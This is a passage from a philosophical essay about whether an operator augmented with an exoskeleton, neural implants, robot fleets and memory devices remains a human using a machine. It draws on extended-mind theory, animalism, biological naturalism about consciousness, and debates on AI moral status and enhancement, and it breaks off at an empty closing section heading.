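*Doom Researching* (2026) describes Clark's response as "extended cognitive hygiene", a set of critical practices for making sure that the thinking people delegate improves rather than degrades their own. People already choose which ideas to let into their biological minds, and he asks them to take the same care over what an AI system does in their place. A system that generates its own content isn't trustworthy just because it is available and fluent. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark says that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is "properly integrated with the stuff known by the bio-core", and he expects personalised AI to make this common. He also sees a weakness in the condition of constant availability, and New Scientist reports his concern that people who extend their minds with online services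 become vulnerable if those services go down, for instance in a power cut.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, doubt that someone can use a language model carefully and also make it an extension of their mind. Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but a sensible person checks a language model because it tends to sound confident whether or not it is right. The researchers conclude that a well-used model is, strictly, "consulted, not extended", because extension requires automatic trust. Careless users do trust the model automatically, but they think worse as a result.

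A defender of Clark could reply that automatic endorsement is too strict a requirement even for biological memory. Inga may doubt her memory of the address and look it up, but the memory is still hers. She has a rough sense of when her memory is likely to fail, and an experienced user might acquire the same sense for an AI system. This reply saves the thesis, but it means that whether a system is part of someone's mind depends on that person's skill. The same program could then be part of a veteran operator's mind but only a source of advice for a trainee. Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which drops the requirement of automatic endorsement. The term also covers dangers that notebooks do not pose, such as the manipulation of users through the extender.

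Authorship is another difference, besides trust. According to *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things* (2024), many people feel that an extended process stops being a person's own unless she keeps some control or authorship. The paper compares generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements. The online replies that Grok drafted for Bradford Smith are an example. In case 3 the program shapes a movement rather than a sentence, so authorship may seem less important there, unless the movement puts a colleague at risk.

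### Haraway's cyborg

Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, also claimed that people had already become cyborgs, but for a different reason. In *A Cyborg Manifesto*, a political essay first published in 1985 and addressed to socialist feminists, she described three boundaries that late twentieth-century science had made leaky: between humans and animals, between organisms and machines, and between the physical and the non-physical. She treated the boundary between organisms and machines as a border war over who controls production, reproduction and the imagination.

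In Haraway's account, Western thought had long divided the world into pairs, such as mind and body, culture and nature, or male and female, in which one side dominated the other. People used these pairs to justify ruling over women, workers, people of colour, animals and the natural world. Some feminists responded by siding with nature and the body, but Haraway thought this left the pairs in place. She proposed the cyborg as a figure for a different politics because it has no natural state to return to and so can't base its claims on one. In this politics, people could form alliances around shared aims without first agreeing on what a woman naturally is.

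Haraway described the cyborg as the offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, and she was not celebrating machines. She wrote about the women in Asian factories who assembled the electronics that the new order depended on. She wanted her readers to enjoy the confusion of boundaries and to take responsibility for how they draw them.

Clark's claim is about how thinking works, and it would be true or false whoever profited from it. Haraway's is about what people have used the division between organism and machine to do, and it could be true even if all thinking takes place inside the skull. In the waste store, Clark would want to know whether the powered suit is part of the woman's cognition, while a follower of Haraway would ask who owns the suit's records of her back and whether the firm pays her less now that the suit does the lifting. Haraway wanted to redraw the boundary because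 it settles who works for whom, so she also gives little support to anyone who thinks it has become meaningless.

### Humanistic intelligence

Engineers have their own version of the claim that person and device merge. In *The Society of Intelligent Veillance* (2013), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the wearable-computing engineer Steve Mann defined humanistic intelligence as intelligence that arises from a human being in the feedback loop of a computational process, with human and computer inextricably intertwined. They expected that once a wearable computer matched the brain's intelligence, a superhuman intelligence would emerge from the pair within a single cyborg being.

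The definition excludes case 4, because the loop no longer runs through the woman. It fits the suit and the implant well, but it does not show that either forms one being with her. A driver and a car are also in a feedback loop, and nobody counts them as one being. The claim that the woman and the device form a single being needs a separate argument, and so does the claim that this being is superior. Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI systems that simply pool their efforts often do worse than the better of the two would alone. They rely partly on a synthesis of 106 experiments, most of which used simple classifiers older than today's language models, so its figures may not describe current systems. The finding still undermines the assumption that a stronger computer automatically makes a stronger pair.

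### Coupled to a mind or part of one

The most persistent critics of the extended mind are the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. They accuse its defenders of assuming that an object closely coupled to a thinking process must be part of that process, which does not follow. They illustrate the mistake with a joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. Their other example is the metal strip in an old thermostat. The strip bends as the air in the room warms and cools, so the two are coupled, but only the strip bends. Similarly, Otto's thinking may constantly depend on his notebook and still take place entirely in Otto.

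Clark replies that no single neuron thinks that two and two make four either. Neurons belong to a mind because of what they contribute to a larger system, and he claims only that the notebook does the same. This answers the joke and shows that the argument was never meant to rest on coupling alone. The air in the room would not count as part of a mind, because it does nothing that we would call thinking if it happened in a head.

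Adams and Aizawa then ask what makes a contribution cognitive. They answer that thinking involves states that have meaning in themselves. The ink in Otto's notebook means an address only because people agreed on what the letters stand for, whereas Inga's memory needs no such agreement. Clark replies that people can also picture conventional symbols, such as written numerals or diagrams, in their heads. If thinking can use these symbols inside the head, the notebook can't be excluded from Otto's thinking just because its symbols are conventional. The critics can reply that even a pictured numeral depends on brain states whose meaning owes nothing to convention. By this point the two sides are arguing about theories of meaning rather than about Otto.

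Robert Rupert makes a more modest objection. He accepts that people rely heavily on their surroundings, but holds that tools support a mind without being part of it. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, this embedded view differs from the extended one only over whether some parts of the environment are literally parts of the mind. Rupert's case rests partly on memory experiments. People remember a pair of words better if they invent the link between them, and they find it harder to learn a new partner for a word that already has one. Otto's notebook shows neither effect, since an entry he copied is as legible as one he made up, and a new address does not make the old one harder to read. A psychologist who classed both notebooks and brains as "memory" would find few laws that held for both.

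Clark answers that these quirks are not essential to memory. If we met a creature whose brain stored facts without them, we would still say it remembered things. This is plausible, but it sets a loose standard for memory, which may include more than Clark wants.

Other defenders give up the comparison with the brain and argue that tools are valuable because they work differently. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark on inner and outer contributions that are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". On this version, an implant that plans a reach in a way no brain does can count as part of the same system as the brain. But the parity principle's argument depended on likeness, so this version can't rely on it and needs another account of when two different things are integrated enough to be one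 system.

One weakness of the parity principle is that it can be applied in reverse. We would normally say that Otto is reading when he consults his notebook. If he had a similar notebook inside his head and consulted it in the same way, perhaps he would be reading then too, as the Terminator may be. People start with the inner or the outer case depending on which description they already find natural, so the principle won't persuade someone who starts with the other case.

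Experiments may not help choose between the extended and embedded views. Transformer reports on a University College London study in which a part of the brain that normally reflects future plans became less active when people set themselves an external reminder. A defender of Clark can say that the plan had moved into the reminder, and Rupert can say that the brain was relying on a support. Both views also predict that Otto will get lost without his notebook. *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* notes that Clark himself has admitted that the extended view may be impossible to prove empirically.

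The extended view and Rupert's view differ less in practice than the intensity of the dispute suggests. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that a company that disrupts an AI system someone is actively reasoning with owes a justification proportionate to what it cuts off, even if the system is only scaffolding. Rupert could agree. The views differ more where the law treats bodies and property differently, because only the extended view gives a reason to regard smashing the notebook as something like assault.

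Rupert's description is simpler for most of the devices in the waste store, and it leaves nothing out. The remote arm and the forty machines help the woman move drums, and calling them parts of her mind would not help an engineer predict what happens next. The planning program in case 3 is harder to classify, because an account of how she reaches for a drum is badly incomplete without it. Clark and Chalmers also mention a plug-in module for extra short-term memory, which resembles case 5. Their view seems strongest there, since anyone who denies that such a module is part of her mind has to explain why the tissue it replaced was part of it.

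### Whether the line disappears or moves

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto still has a boundary. It includes his notebook but not the museum's own leaflet, which he has never seen. The four conditions would be unnecessary if everything he might use were already part of him. *From computers to cultivation*, which takes a biological view, makes the same point about the thesis in general, describing its aim as redrawing the boundaries of the cognitive system without treating every kind of resource as the same.

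The new boundary is less convenient than skin because it is blurred, as Clark and Chalmers accept, and can shift within a working day, as when the woman stops probing drums with the remote arm and starts lifting them. It also crosses the material line, since paper and silicon can now be part of a person. The thesis does not change the legal line, and a court would still list the notebook among Otto's possessions.

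Clark has usually put a living body at the centre of whatever the boundary encloses. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his formula, "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound." Taken literally, this keeps a firm distinction between the person at the core and the equipment she recruits. But it assumes that the core has to be alive, and the arguments about Tetris and Otto give no reason why it must be.

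Smart and colleagues tested this with a chatbot called Digital Andy, which answers questions using passages from 58 of Clark's publications. The language model relies on an external database for these passages, much as Otto relies on his notebook. But Otto decides when to open his notebook, whereas a separate app starts each exchange with the model, searches the database, gives the model the passages and collects the answer. The paper concludes that the model's abilities are probably not the ones being extended, and that the model could as easily be called part of the app. A footnote attributes this conclusion to the lead author, because the three co-authors disagree about how much it matters who starts the process.

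If it does matter, the operator can end up on the wrong side. Suppose one of the forty machines in case 4 meets a drum with a scorched label. It sends the woman a photograph, and she types "solvent". The machine began the exchange, used her answer and decided what to do next. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* discusses systems of this kind, in which a machine's processing extends to include a human being. There is still a line around the system doing the thinking, but a machine is now at its centre, and for the few seconds she spends on the label, the woman serves the machine as a notebook serves a person.

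## The view that an augmented operator remains a human being using a machine

People who hold this view can accept that the machine does most of the work. A train carries a passenger across a country, and nobody thinks this makes her partly a machine. In the waste store, the program in case 3 may plan every reach better than the woman could, and the machine in case 4 may need her input only when it can't read a label. On this view, she is still a human being using a machine, however the work is divided.

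The view is supported by three independent arguments, which concern what kind of thing a person is, what it takes to have experiences, and how to hold people accountable for what their machines do.

### A person as a living organism

Animalism is the view that we are animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a claim about our basic nature, like the claims that we are immaterial or that we are not substances at all. Most people would agree that the woman in the waste store has a human body. An animalist also says that she is the human organism standing at the window.

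The philosopher Eric Olson is animalism's best-known defender. In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, he points out that anyone who looks in a mirror sees an animal exactly their size that behaves just as they do. In *Replies* (2008), he adds that he sees no good reason to deny that this animal thinks his thoughts. If it does, and there is only one thinker in front of the mirror, he is the animal.

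Organisms persist differently from statues or machines. Belshaw's *Animals, Identity and Persistence* quotes Olson, who compares an organism to a fountain. Matter flows through a living thing, which keeps its form only by constantly repairing damage, removing waste, fighting infection and digesting food. Olson thinks this explains how a human being can start as a microscopic embryo, grow by a factor of several trillion and survive the loss of her arms and legs. With enough life support, she might even survive as just a head.

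On this account, something is part of an organism only if the organism's life processes take it up. Francescotti (2025), in *Bodies and Their Parts*, calls this the Life Account and explains why Olson excludes artificial hips and pacemakers. A steel hip takes no nutrients from the blood, and it doesn't heal or form scar tissue. It is like a dialysis machine, which nobody counts as part of the patient connected to it. The same goes for a pacemaker. A patient may need one to survive, but she also needs the air in the room, which isn't part of her.

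The neural implant in case 3 also fails this test, because it runs on a battery and cannot mend a broken electrode. Any scar tissue that forms around it is part of the woman, but the implant itself is not. The remote arm, the suit and the forty machines are even further from passing. By this test, a device can be a machine she uses even if it is inside her skull.

Francescotti thinks the test is too strict, because a clump of dead cells can be part of a body even though it plays no role in metabolism. He proposes that a part must lie within the body's boundary and be involved in the body's own contribution to at least one of its properties. He adds a further condition so that a stomach and a foreign object inside it don't count together as one part. He argues that a pacemaker meets this standard, unlike a cotton ball that a surgeon leaves in a patient's stomach, because the pacemaker's working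 is part of the circulation of the blood and because nobody subtracts its weight when weighing the patient. The point about weight is unconvincing, since a nurse wouldn't subtract the cotton ball's weight either. The point about circulation is better, and it might extend to a neural implant if sending commands to the arm is something the woman's body does.

An example in *Animalism and Brains* supports Olson. Suppose doctors replace Jones's heart with a roomful of medical machinery. Few people would say that Jones has grown to fill the room, or that a technician who changes a component is performing surgery on her. But the size of an organ shouldn't matter, so it is hard to see why a small artificial heart in her chest would be part of her if the machinery is not. Francescotti can reply that the machinery lies outside her body's boundary, but then location decides which of two devices that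 do the same job is part of her.

This dispute makes only a small difference to the view. If Francescotti is right about pacemakers and the same reasoning covers implants, the woman in case 3 is still an organism, a human being with a small electronic part. The view's defenders would only have to drop the claim that she uses the implant, since people don't ordinarily say that they use their livers.

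### How much replacement an organism survives

In case 5, artificial parts have taken over some of the woman's memory and planning. On Olson's account, which parts surgeons replace matters much more than how many. According to Belshaw, Olson's book *The Human Animal* (1997) holds that an animal lasts as long as it keeps the capacity to direct its own vital functions, such as breathing. In human beings that capacity depends on the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. The woman in case 5 still has hers, so she is the same human being. If surgeons replaced only her brainstem with an inorganic device, she would cease to exist, even if they did it gradually and she stayed conscious throughout. Olson's reason is that nothing with an inorganic brainstem could be an animal.

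Belshaw finds this hard to believe. He imagines surgeons who connect a patient to a large machine that does the brainstem's job, remove the brainstem, and then fit a compact replacement. Regulation never lapses, and the patient looks and talks as before. Even if no machine can be part of an animal, there may still be an animal there, just as there is when a patient has a pacemaker. Olson's defenders can reply that a pacemaker only prompts one organ, while a brainstem regulates the whole body, and an organism has to regulate itself. Belshaw accepts that organisms are regulated systems but sees no good reason why the regulation must come from within. Incubators seem to support him, since a premature baby may depend on one to keep her temperature steady, and nobody doubts that she is a living organism. But if regulation can come from outside, Olson's account no longer sets a sharp limit on how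 much replacement an organism can survive.

Suppose instead that surgeons leave the woman's brainstem alone and replace the rest of her brain with devices. On Olson's account, the organism survives and the devices are not parts of it, so everything we would call her memory, planning and conversation goes on in equipment she is merely connected to. Olson can accept this, since he also thinks that a person survives in a permanent vegetative state. But the view that she remains a human being using a machine requires a user as well as a human being, and it's not clear that anyone is using the devices.

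Some animalists avoid both results by allowing us to outlive our biology. Francescotti (2021), in *Animalism with Psychology*, describes two such accounts. Simon Langford's account allows a person to persist through either biological or psychological continuity, as long as there is only one candidate for being her. Rory Madden's account requires that she keep enough of the capacities typical of human animals, from digesting food to recognising faces. Both accounts seem to let the woman survive the replacement of all her living tissue. Many people would expect her to survive, but this weakens animalism as a defence of the line, because she could then stop being an animal and still exist.

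The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker believed that if artificial parts gradually replaced all of hers, she would be the resulting machine. Olson answers that Baker is an organism, and that no organism could become an inorganic machine. His view still allows for people who aren't animals. In a defence of animalism, he writes that reflecting on what a person is doesn't seem to rule out inorganic people. He also told Belshaw that someone could in principle construct an organism from metal parts.

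These concessions move the boundary so that it separates things that sustain themselves by living from things that don't. This matches a boundary based on material only because today's organisms grew and today's machines were made in factories. If an implant fed on blood sugar and healed after damage, there would be a good case for counting it as part of the woman, whatever it was made of.

Olson worries most about a problem that arises even without surgery. If the animal thinks, then its head and brain apparently think too, so how does the woman know which of them she is? One could add the woman and her implant, taken together, as another candidate. Olson admits that he has no good solution. He is inclined to say that heads don't exist, only animals and particles, though he says he likes this part least. He keeps animals because the particles of a live cat form a unified thing if any particles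 do. A woman and a remote arm lack this kind of unity, since each carries on much as before when someone unplugs the arm. This is a reason to deny that she is the human–machine system, but it depends on a theory that also denies that heads exist.

### Experience and being alive

Animalism concerns what the woman is and leaves open which things can feel. The argument from experience is meant to show that she is the only one in the system who can feel. The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives the most developed form of this argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and he opposes computational functionalism, the theory that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware performs them.

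One premise is that what a brain computes probably can't be separated from its metabolism, the chemistry by which cells get energy and rebuild themselves. A program can move from one computer to another because its work doesn't depend on the material that carries it out, but brains seem to be different. According to Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, some neurons interact specifically with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism.

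Another premise is that living things, unlike machines, must maintain themselves, a process biologists call autopoiesis. A cell continually makes its own components, including the membrane that holds it together, and if it stops, it soon ceases to be a cell. A computer doesn't have to do anything to remain a computer, and it can stay switched off for a year without harm.

According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Some of these predictions are about the body itself, including its heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry, and they help keep the body within the limits it can survive. Seth suggests that emotions and the basic feeling of being a self arise from this regulation. If he is right, fear is closely tied to the control of a body that can die, and a system with nothing to keep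 alive may have no basis for fear.

The argument implies that all the experience in cases 1 to 4 of the waste store example is probably the woman's. The program can plan reaches without feeling anything when a drum slips. Case 5 is less clear, because a device that reproduces a neuron's signals but not its metabolism might add nothing to her experience, but a well-known argument about replacing neurons one at a time supports the opposite conclusion.

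Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, counts him among those who doubt that AI can be conscious, at least while it runs on hardware like today's. A manufactured system that was alive in the relevant way could therefore have experiences, as the woman does.

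In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, the philosopher Johannes Kleiner considers the approach indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Prediction is the easiest example, since language models work by predicting text. Some robots also return to a charger before their batteries run out, which is a crude kind of self-maintenance. Seth can reply that these robots don't rebuild themselves and that their chemistry doesn't depend on whether they succeed in maintaining themselves, but then he has to explain why the chemistry matters.

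People often support Seth's conclusion by noting that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. Critics have also attacked this comparison. One participant in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replies that a simulated calculator really does add numbers. The hurricane comparison supports Seth only if consciousness is more like rain than like arithmetic, which is the point in dispute. Another participant agrees with the reply but has yet to see a compelling argument that consciousness is like arithmetic.

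A critic in the same discussion objects to the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how systems that persist keep themselves within expected states. Seth uses the principle to connect prediction with self-maintenance. The critic thinks that anyone who accepts it should consider language models more likely to be conscious. Whether or not that is right, the principle is so general that it is hard to separate living things from everything else with it.

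There isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether Seth or these critics are right. Every being that we confidently regard as conscious is alive, but each also has a nervous system, an evolutionary history and a carbon-based chemistry, and no experiment has shown which of these matters. Seth's argument is a good reason to doubt that the arm and the program feel anything, but it wouldn't justify ignoring evidence that some future machine did.

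Thomas Fuchs, a German psychiatrist and philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of embodiment, or how experience depends on having a living body. He holds that it is the whole person who thinks and feels, and that the brain mediates between the body and its surroundings. Hunger, tiredness and anxiety involve the stomach, the muscles and the heart as well as the head. On this account, the woman at the joystick can become so practised that she seems to touch the drum through the remote arm, as a blind person feels the pavement through a cane. The arm extends where she can feel things, but the feeling still belongs to her living body and not to the arm.

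Fuchs's approach suggests that replacing the body below the neck could profoundly change a person's experience, whereas for Olson it needn't affect whether she survives. People whose spinal cords are severed high in the neck lose most bodily sensation but still have rich experiences, which might seem to count against Fuchs. Fuchs can correctly reply that their brains still exchange hormones with the body, and that the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart and gut, doesn't run through the spinal cord. But this remaining connection to the body doesn't show that experience would stop if a machine supplied the same signals.

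### Keeping people answerable

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, defends the line between human and machine for a practical reason. She argues that people should build machines as tools and treat them as tools. If we call a machine an agent, the people who design, sell, own and operate it can blame it for what they chose to make or release.

Suppose one of the forty machines in case 4 takes a new route round the blocked aisle and breaks a colleague's leg. If the firm can say that the fleet made the decision, the colleague can only complain about something that has no money, can't fear a penalty and can't regret what it did. If the fleet is a tool, he can ask who designed the route planner, who tested it near people, and who told the staff the aisle was safe.

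Finding someone to hold responsible is already difficult. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020), a person with a privacy claim may have to identify the responsible legal entity, prove the action and perhaps the intent, find a court that will hear the case, and get the court to enforce its decision. If the machine were also a possible defendant, companies would have another way to delay the claim at the first step.

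Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders took the opposite position in 2004. According to *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024), they thought that ethics had paid far more attention to who deserves moral consideration than to who can act morally, and that this left individual people with more and more responsibility. Others had proposed counting governments and corporations as moral agents, but Floridi and Sanders thought this was still too centred on human beings and that some artificial agents should count as well.

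They identify a real problem. The woman in case 4 gave one instruction, and it would be unfair to blame her for every turn that forty machines made before Friday. Bryson's argument doesn't require blaming her, but it doesn't rule it out either, because calling the fleet a tool implies only that some person or company should answer for it. The blame may then fall on whoever was nearest. Still, assigning part of the blame to the fleet wouldn't help her much unless the fleet could pay compensation or learn from being blamed, as her employer and the manufacturer can.

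Treating devices as tools can also protect the person who carries them. If the memory device in case 5 wrongly recorded that a drum was empty, the woman might drop the drum because it was heavier than she expected. She could ask the manufacturer to take responsibility for the fault if the device were considered a product, but if everyone regarded it as her memory, the manufacturer could say that she forgot.

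Like Dewey's reasons for calling something a legal person, these are reasons to draw a line, and they would be just as good even if no such line existed in nature. If the forty machines acted for reasons or could suffer, the benefits of calling them tools would not make the description true, and might not make it fair.

Bryson answers part of this by arguing that people decide which machines to build, so they can decide not to build any that would deserve blame or protection. The line would then remain because people chose to keep it. But this requires every manufacturer to show restraint and to know which designs to avoid. For machines that might suffer, they would need to know which designs could produce experience, and Seth and his critics still disagree about that.

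## The view that capacities matter and the human–machine line does not

On the fourth view, moral status depends on what a being can feel, want and understand. Once we know these things about the woman in the waste store, we learn nothing more about how much she counts by asking how much of her was manufactured. Bryson advises people not to build machines that would deserve protection. That advice would be pointless if nothing manufactured could ever deserve it, so even someone who wants to keep the line between human and machine can allow that something else matters more.

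The case for this view starts with the reasons people give for not hurting someone. It is wrong to drop a drum on a colleague's foot because it would hurt, he doesn't want it to happen, and it would spoil his plans. None of these reasons is about what his foot is made of. They would apply equally to an alien who could feel pain and make plans, but they don't apply to a corpse, even though it is made of human tissue.

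In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) distinguish two capacities that philosophers often link to moral status. Sentience is the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain. Sapience is a set of abilities associated with higher intelligence, including self-awareness and responding to reasons. On a common view, a mouse is sentient, so hurting it requires a good enough reason, while an ordinary adult human is also sapient and therefore has a higher status. Babies are a difficulty for this view because they are not yet sapient. Some philosophers respond that a being can also have status by belonging to a kind that normally has these capacities, or through its relation to someone who has them.

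### Equal treatment across materials

Under Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material that makes this possible. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, had already compared "carbon-chauvinism" to racism because silicon and carbon, like skin colours, have no moral importance in themselves.

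A companion principle holds that if two beings function alike and have the same experience, it makes no difference to their moral status that one was born and the other designed. Most people already accept this about children conceived through in vitro fertilisation. Origins can still affect what duties others have to a being. Parents have duties to their own child that they would not have to an identical child elsewhere, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that the creators of an artificial mind might have special duties to it.

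The principle doesn't imply that a computer could be conscious. If Seth is right that experience depends on being alive, a silicon copy of the woman would not have the same experience she does, and the principle would not apply to it. Seth could therefore accept the principle and still deny that it protects any existing machine. Although material doesn't matter in itself, it could still be evidence of experience.

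### The no-relevant-difference argument

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, reach a similar conclusion without first deciding which capacities matter. Their argument has two premises:

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must justify this.
2. There are possible artificial intelligences that do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.

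It follows that some possible artificial intelligences deserve about as much consideration as human beings.

The first premise is hard to reject without making ethics arbitrary. If a manager says the fire brigade should rescue one of two workers and ignore the other, he must be able to give a reason, and eye colour is not an adequate one.

Most critics attack the second premise, perhaps by arguing that an artificial being could never be conscious, have free will or show real insight. Schwitzgebel and Garza connect these objections with John Searle, Ada Lovelace and Roger Penrose, but point out that all three were more cautious. Lovelace was writing about Charles Babbage's planned computing engine, and Searle and Penrose criticised particular ways of building a mind while allowing that others might succeed. Because the second premise needs only one possible design to succeed, the failings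 of present machines cannot refute it, and the argument does not entitle any existing machine to anything.

Another objection is that destroying an artificial being would be less serious because its owner could restore it from a copy. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that someone could build an artificial being as unique and fragile as a human being. The objection is more interesting in case 5. If the supplier keeps a copy of everything in the woman's memory device, breaking the device may do her less harm than destroying the same memories in living tissue. But the copy only reduces how much she loses, and she still counts as much as she did before.

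A third objection is that artificial beings owe their existence to us. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an owner who paid $1,000 to build a robot with a human range of thought and feeling. It costs $10 a month to maintain, and he decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead, saying the robot should be grateful for the time it has had. They compare him to a couple who painlessly kill their nine-year-old son because they would rather buy a boat, and who say they would never have had him if they had expected to keep paying. The couple's excuse is terrible, and the owner's is no better if the robot has the capacities described. Nor would saving the woman's life with brain implants give their supplier the right to switch them off.

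The view depends on what counts as a relevant difference. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, so a body matters only through its effects on these. They ask anyone who thinks that belonging to the human species matters in itself to imagine a society in which some people have artificial brains and neither they nor their friends know it. If the woman learned that a colleague of twenty years was one of them, it would be cruel to start treating him as equipment. The example is persuasive, but Schwitzgebel and Garza stipulate that he has the same psychology as everyone else, and a follower of Seth would doubt that he feels anything at all. The example works better against people who accept that he feels as they do and still think he should count for less.

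### From artificial parts to an artificial being

Schwitzgebel and Garza's second argument starts from the claim that replacing a small part of someone's brain with an artificial one doesn't affect her rights, as long as the new part contributes to her psychology in the same way and doesn't change the relevant relationships. Surgeons could possibly repeat this until she was wholly artificial, so a wholly artificial being could have the same rights as a human being.

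This resembles the argument about the heap of sand, except that each step preserves everything on which status is supposed to depend, as if each grain were replaced with a glass bead instead of removed. The argument's weak point is the condition that each new part contributes exactly what the old one did. If the woman's experience faded slightly with each replacement, that condition would fail from the start, even if her behavior stayed normal.

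If the condition holds in case 5, the woman has the same status as before her operations. Now suppose she has a wholly artificial colleague, built last year, who can feel, want and understand everything she can. By the principles about material and origin, he has the same status as she does, even if the firm bought him and a statute denies him legal personhood. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider counting him for less because he is legally property about as odious as it was to do the same to enslaved humans.

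The forty machines in case 4, by contrast, plan routes very well, but there is no reason to think that they feel anything, so their owner can switch them off without wronging them. A machine that reasoned about its own future as a person does but felt nothing would be a harder case. Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise this possibility and leave open whether such a being would have any moral status. People who base moral status on feeling would say it had none, while people who base it on reason might have to call it a person.

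### Whether greater capacities bring higher status

Surgeons would have little reason to stop at parts that only match the tissue they replace. If they gave the woman a better memory and quicker understanding, and capacities determine moral status, she might come to matter more than her colleagues.

Strength alone doesn't raise this worry. *Weak transhumanism* finds no serious basis for thinking that an enhancement that lets someone run at 100 miles an hour would change their moral status. The same goes for the powered suit in case 2. Intelligence and moral judgement are harder to dismiss, because people often cite them to explain why a person counts for more than a sheep.

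The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that even these enhancements would leave a person's status unchanged. Agar (2012) quotes the main steps of his argument in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. For Buchanan, a person is a being who can reason about what to do and take part in practices of mutual accountability, in which people give each other reasons and answer for what they do. This capacity is a threshold, and reasoning better once above it does not change a person's status, much as a professor of politics gets the same single vote as everyone else. An augmented operator would therefore be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Buchanan adds that nobody has explained what a higher threshold would be like.

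David DeGrazia replies by imagining people whose genes make them far more rational and impartial than we are. They hardly ever deceive themselves or give in to temptation, and they see us as haphazard moral agents. We don't consider a well-trained dog a person just because we can hold it slightly accountable for its behaviour, and these people could say that our accountability is too slight for full status. DeGrazia thinks they would have about as much reason to rank themselves above us as we have to rank ourselves above dogs. Buchanan answers that we can be accountable for reasons, whereas even the cleverest dog cannot be at all. That ability means others have to reason with us instead of just managing our behaviour as they might a dog's, and it is hard to see what comparable change a still greater ability to reason would bring.

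Agar tries to show that a higher status is possible by distinguishing two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no improvement affects status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements don't affect it but large ones may. A language school, for example, puts students with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Similarly, all human beings could be equal because we are all in the same class, and a greatly enhanced operator could still move up to a higher one.

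Agar also explains why nobody can describe the higher class. If a form of reasoning qualifies someone for it, anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it, if only badly, and would already qualify. He infers from the levels we already know that a higher status probably exists. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Since practical reasoning can improve without limit, he thinks the levels are unlikely to stop with us. He compares this to the search for intelligent life on other planets, where people reason from a single known case, while he has three.

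Three cases are still very few, and they do not clearly form a series that would continue. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, and a person differs from a sheep because she can answer for what she does. Each step adds a new kind of capacity, whereas Agar's next step may add only more of one we already have. His explanation of why we can't describe the higher status is also too convenient, since any ruling class could claim that its inferiors could not understand why they ranked lower. Agar would have us defer only to sincere beings who clearly reason better than we do, but they could be better at reasoning in general and still be wrong about whether they have a higher status.

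Much depends on what a higher status would permit. Agar draws on Jeff McMahan's view that people are not absolutely inviolable. For example, it may be right to sacrifice a few power-plant workers to save a town from a failing reactor. If so, there could be beings with a higher status whom it would be wrong to sacrifice even to save that many human lives.

Such emergencies are rare, but Agar also worries about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. We do not allow lethal medical experiments on people even when the benefits would be enormous, but we allow them on monkeys. If people are exempt because they can reason, they will stay exempt whoever else comes to exist, but if they are exempt because no one involved has a higher status, they will lose the exemption once someone does. Agar thinks the second explanation fits our treatment of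 animals better, and he doubts that we would get much in return. Research on rhesus monkeys may lead to a treatment for Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey before its human patients. He concludes that it is wrong to risk creating beings whose needs would take precedence over ours, since we have no duty to create them.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to Agar's claim that a higher status is possible, but not to his conclusion that creating it would be wrong. Douglas argues that benefits could make up for the harms or outweigh them. If enhanced operators cured most diseases, for example, ordinary people might be better off overall despite their weaker protection. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who ranks persons above animals out of respect for their capacities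 must rank radically enhanced people higher still. It calls the resulting danger to everyone else the "inequality of immunity problem".

Buchanan's view explains the ban on lethal experiments more naturally than Agar's does, which is a reason to accept it. People can refuse to take part and give reasons that others ought to answer, and they keep this ability even if someone else is cleverer. Buchanan's view would also be the most comfortable one for unenhanced people, but that is no evidence that it is true.

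DeGrazia himself is tentatively inclined to give up levels of status altogether. In his preferred view, every sentient being has the same status, and we may treat beings differently because their interests differ. An augmented operator would then have no higher status than anyone else, but might still have much more at stake.

### A rescue in the waste store

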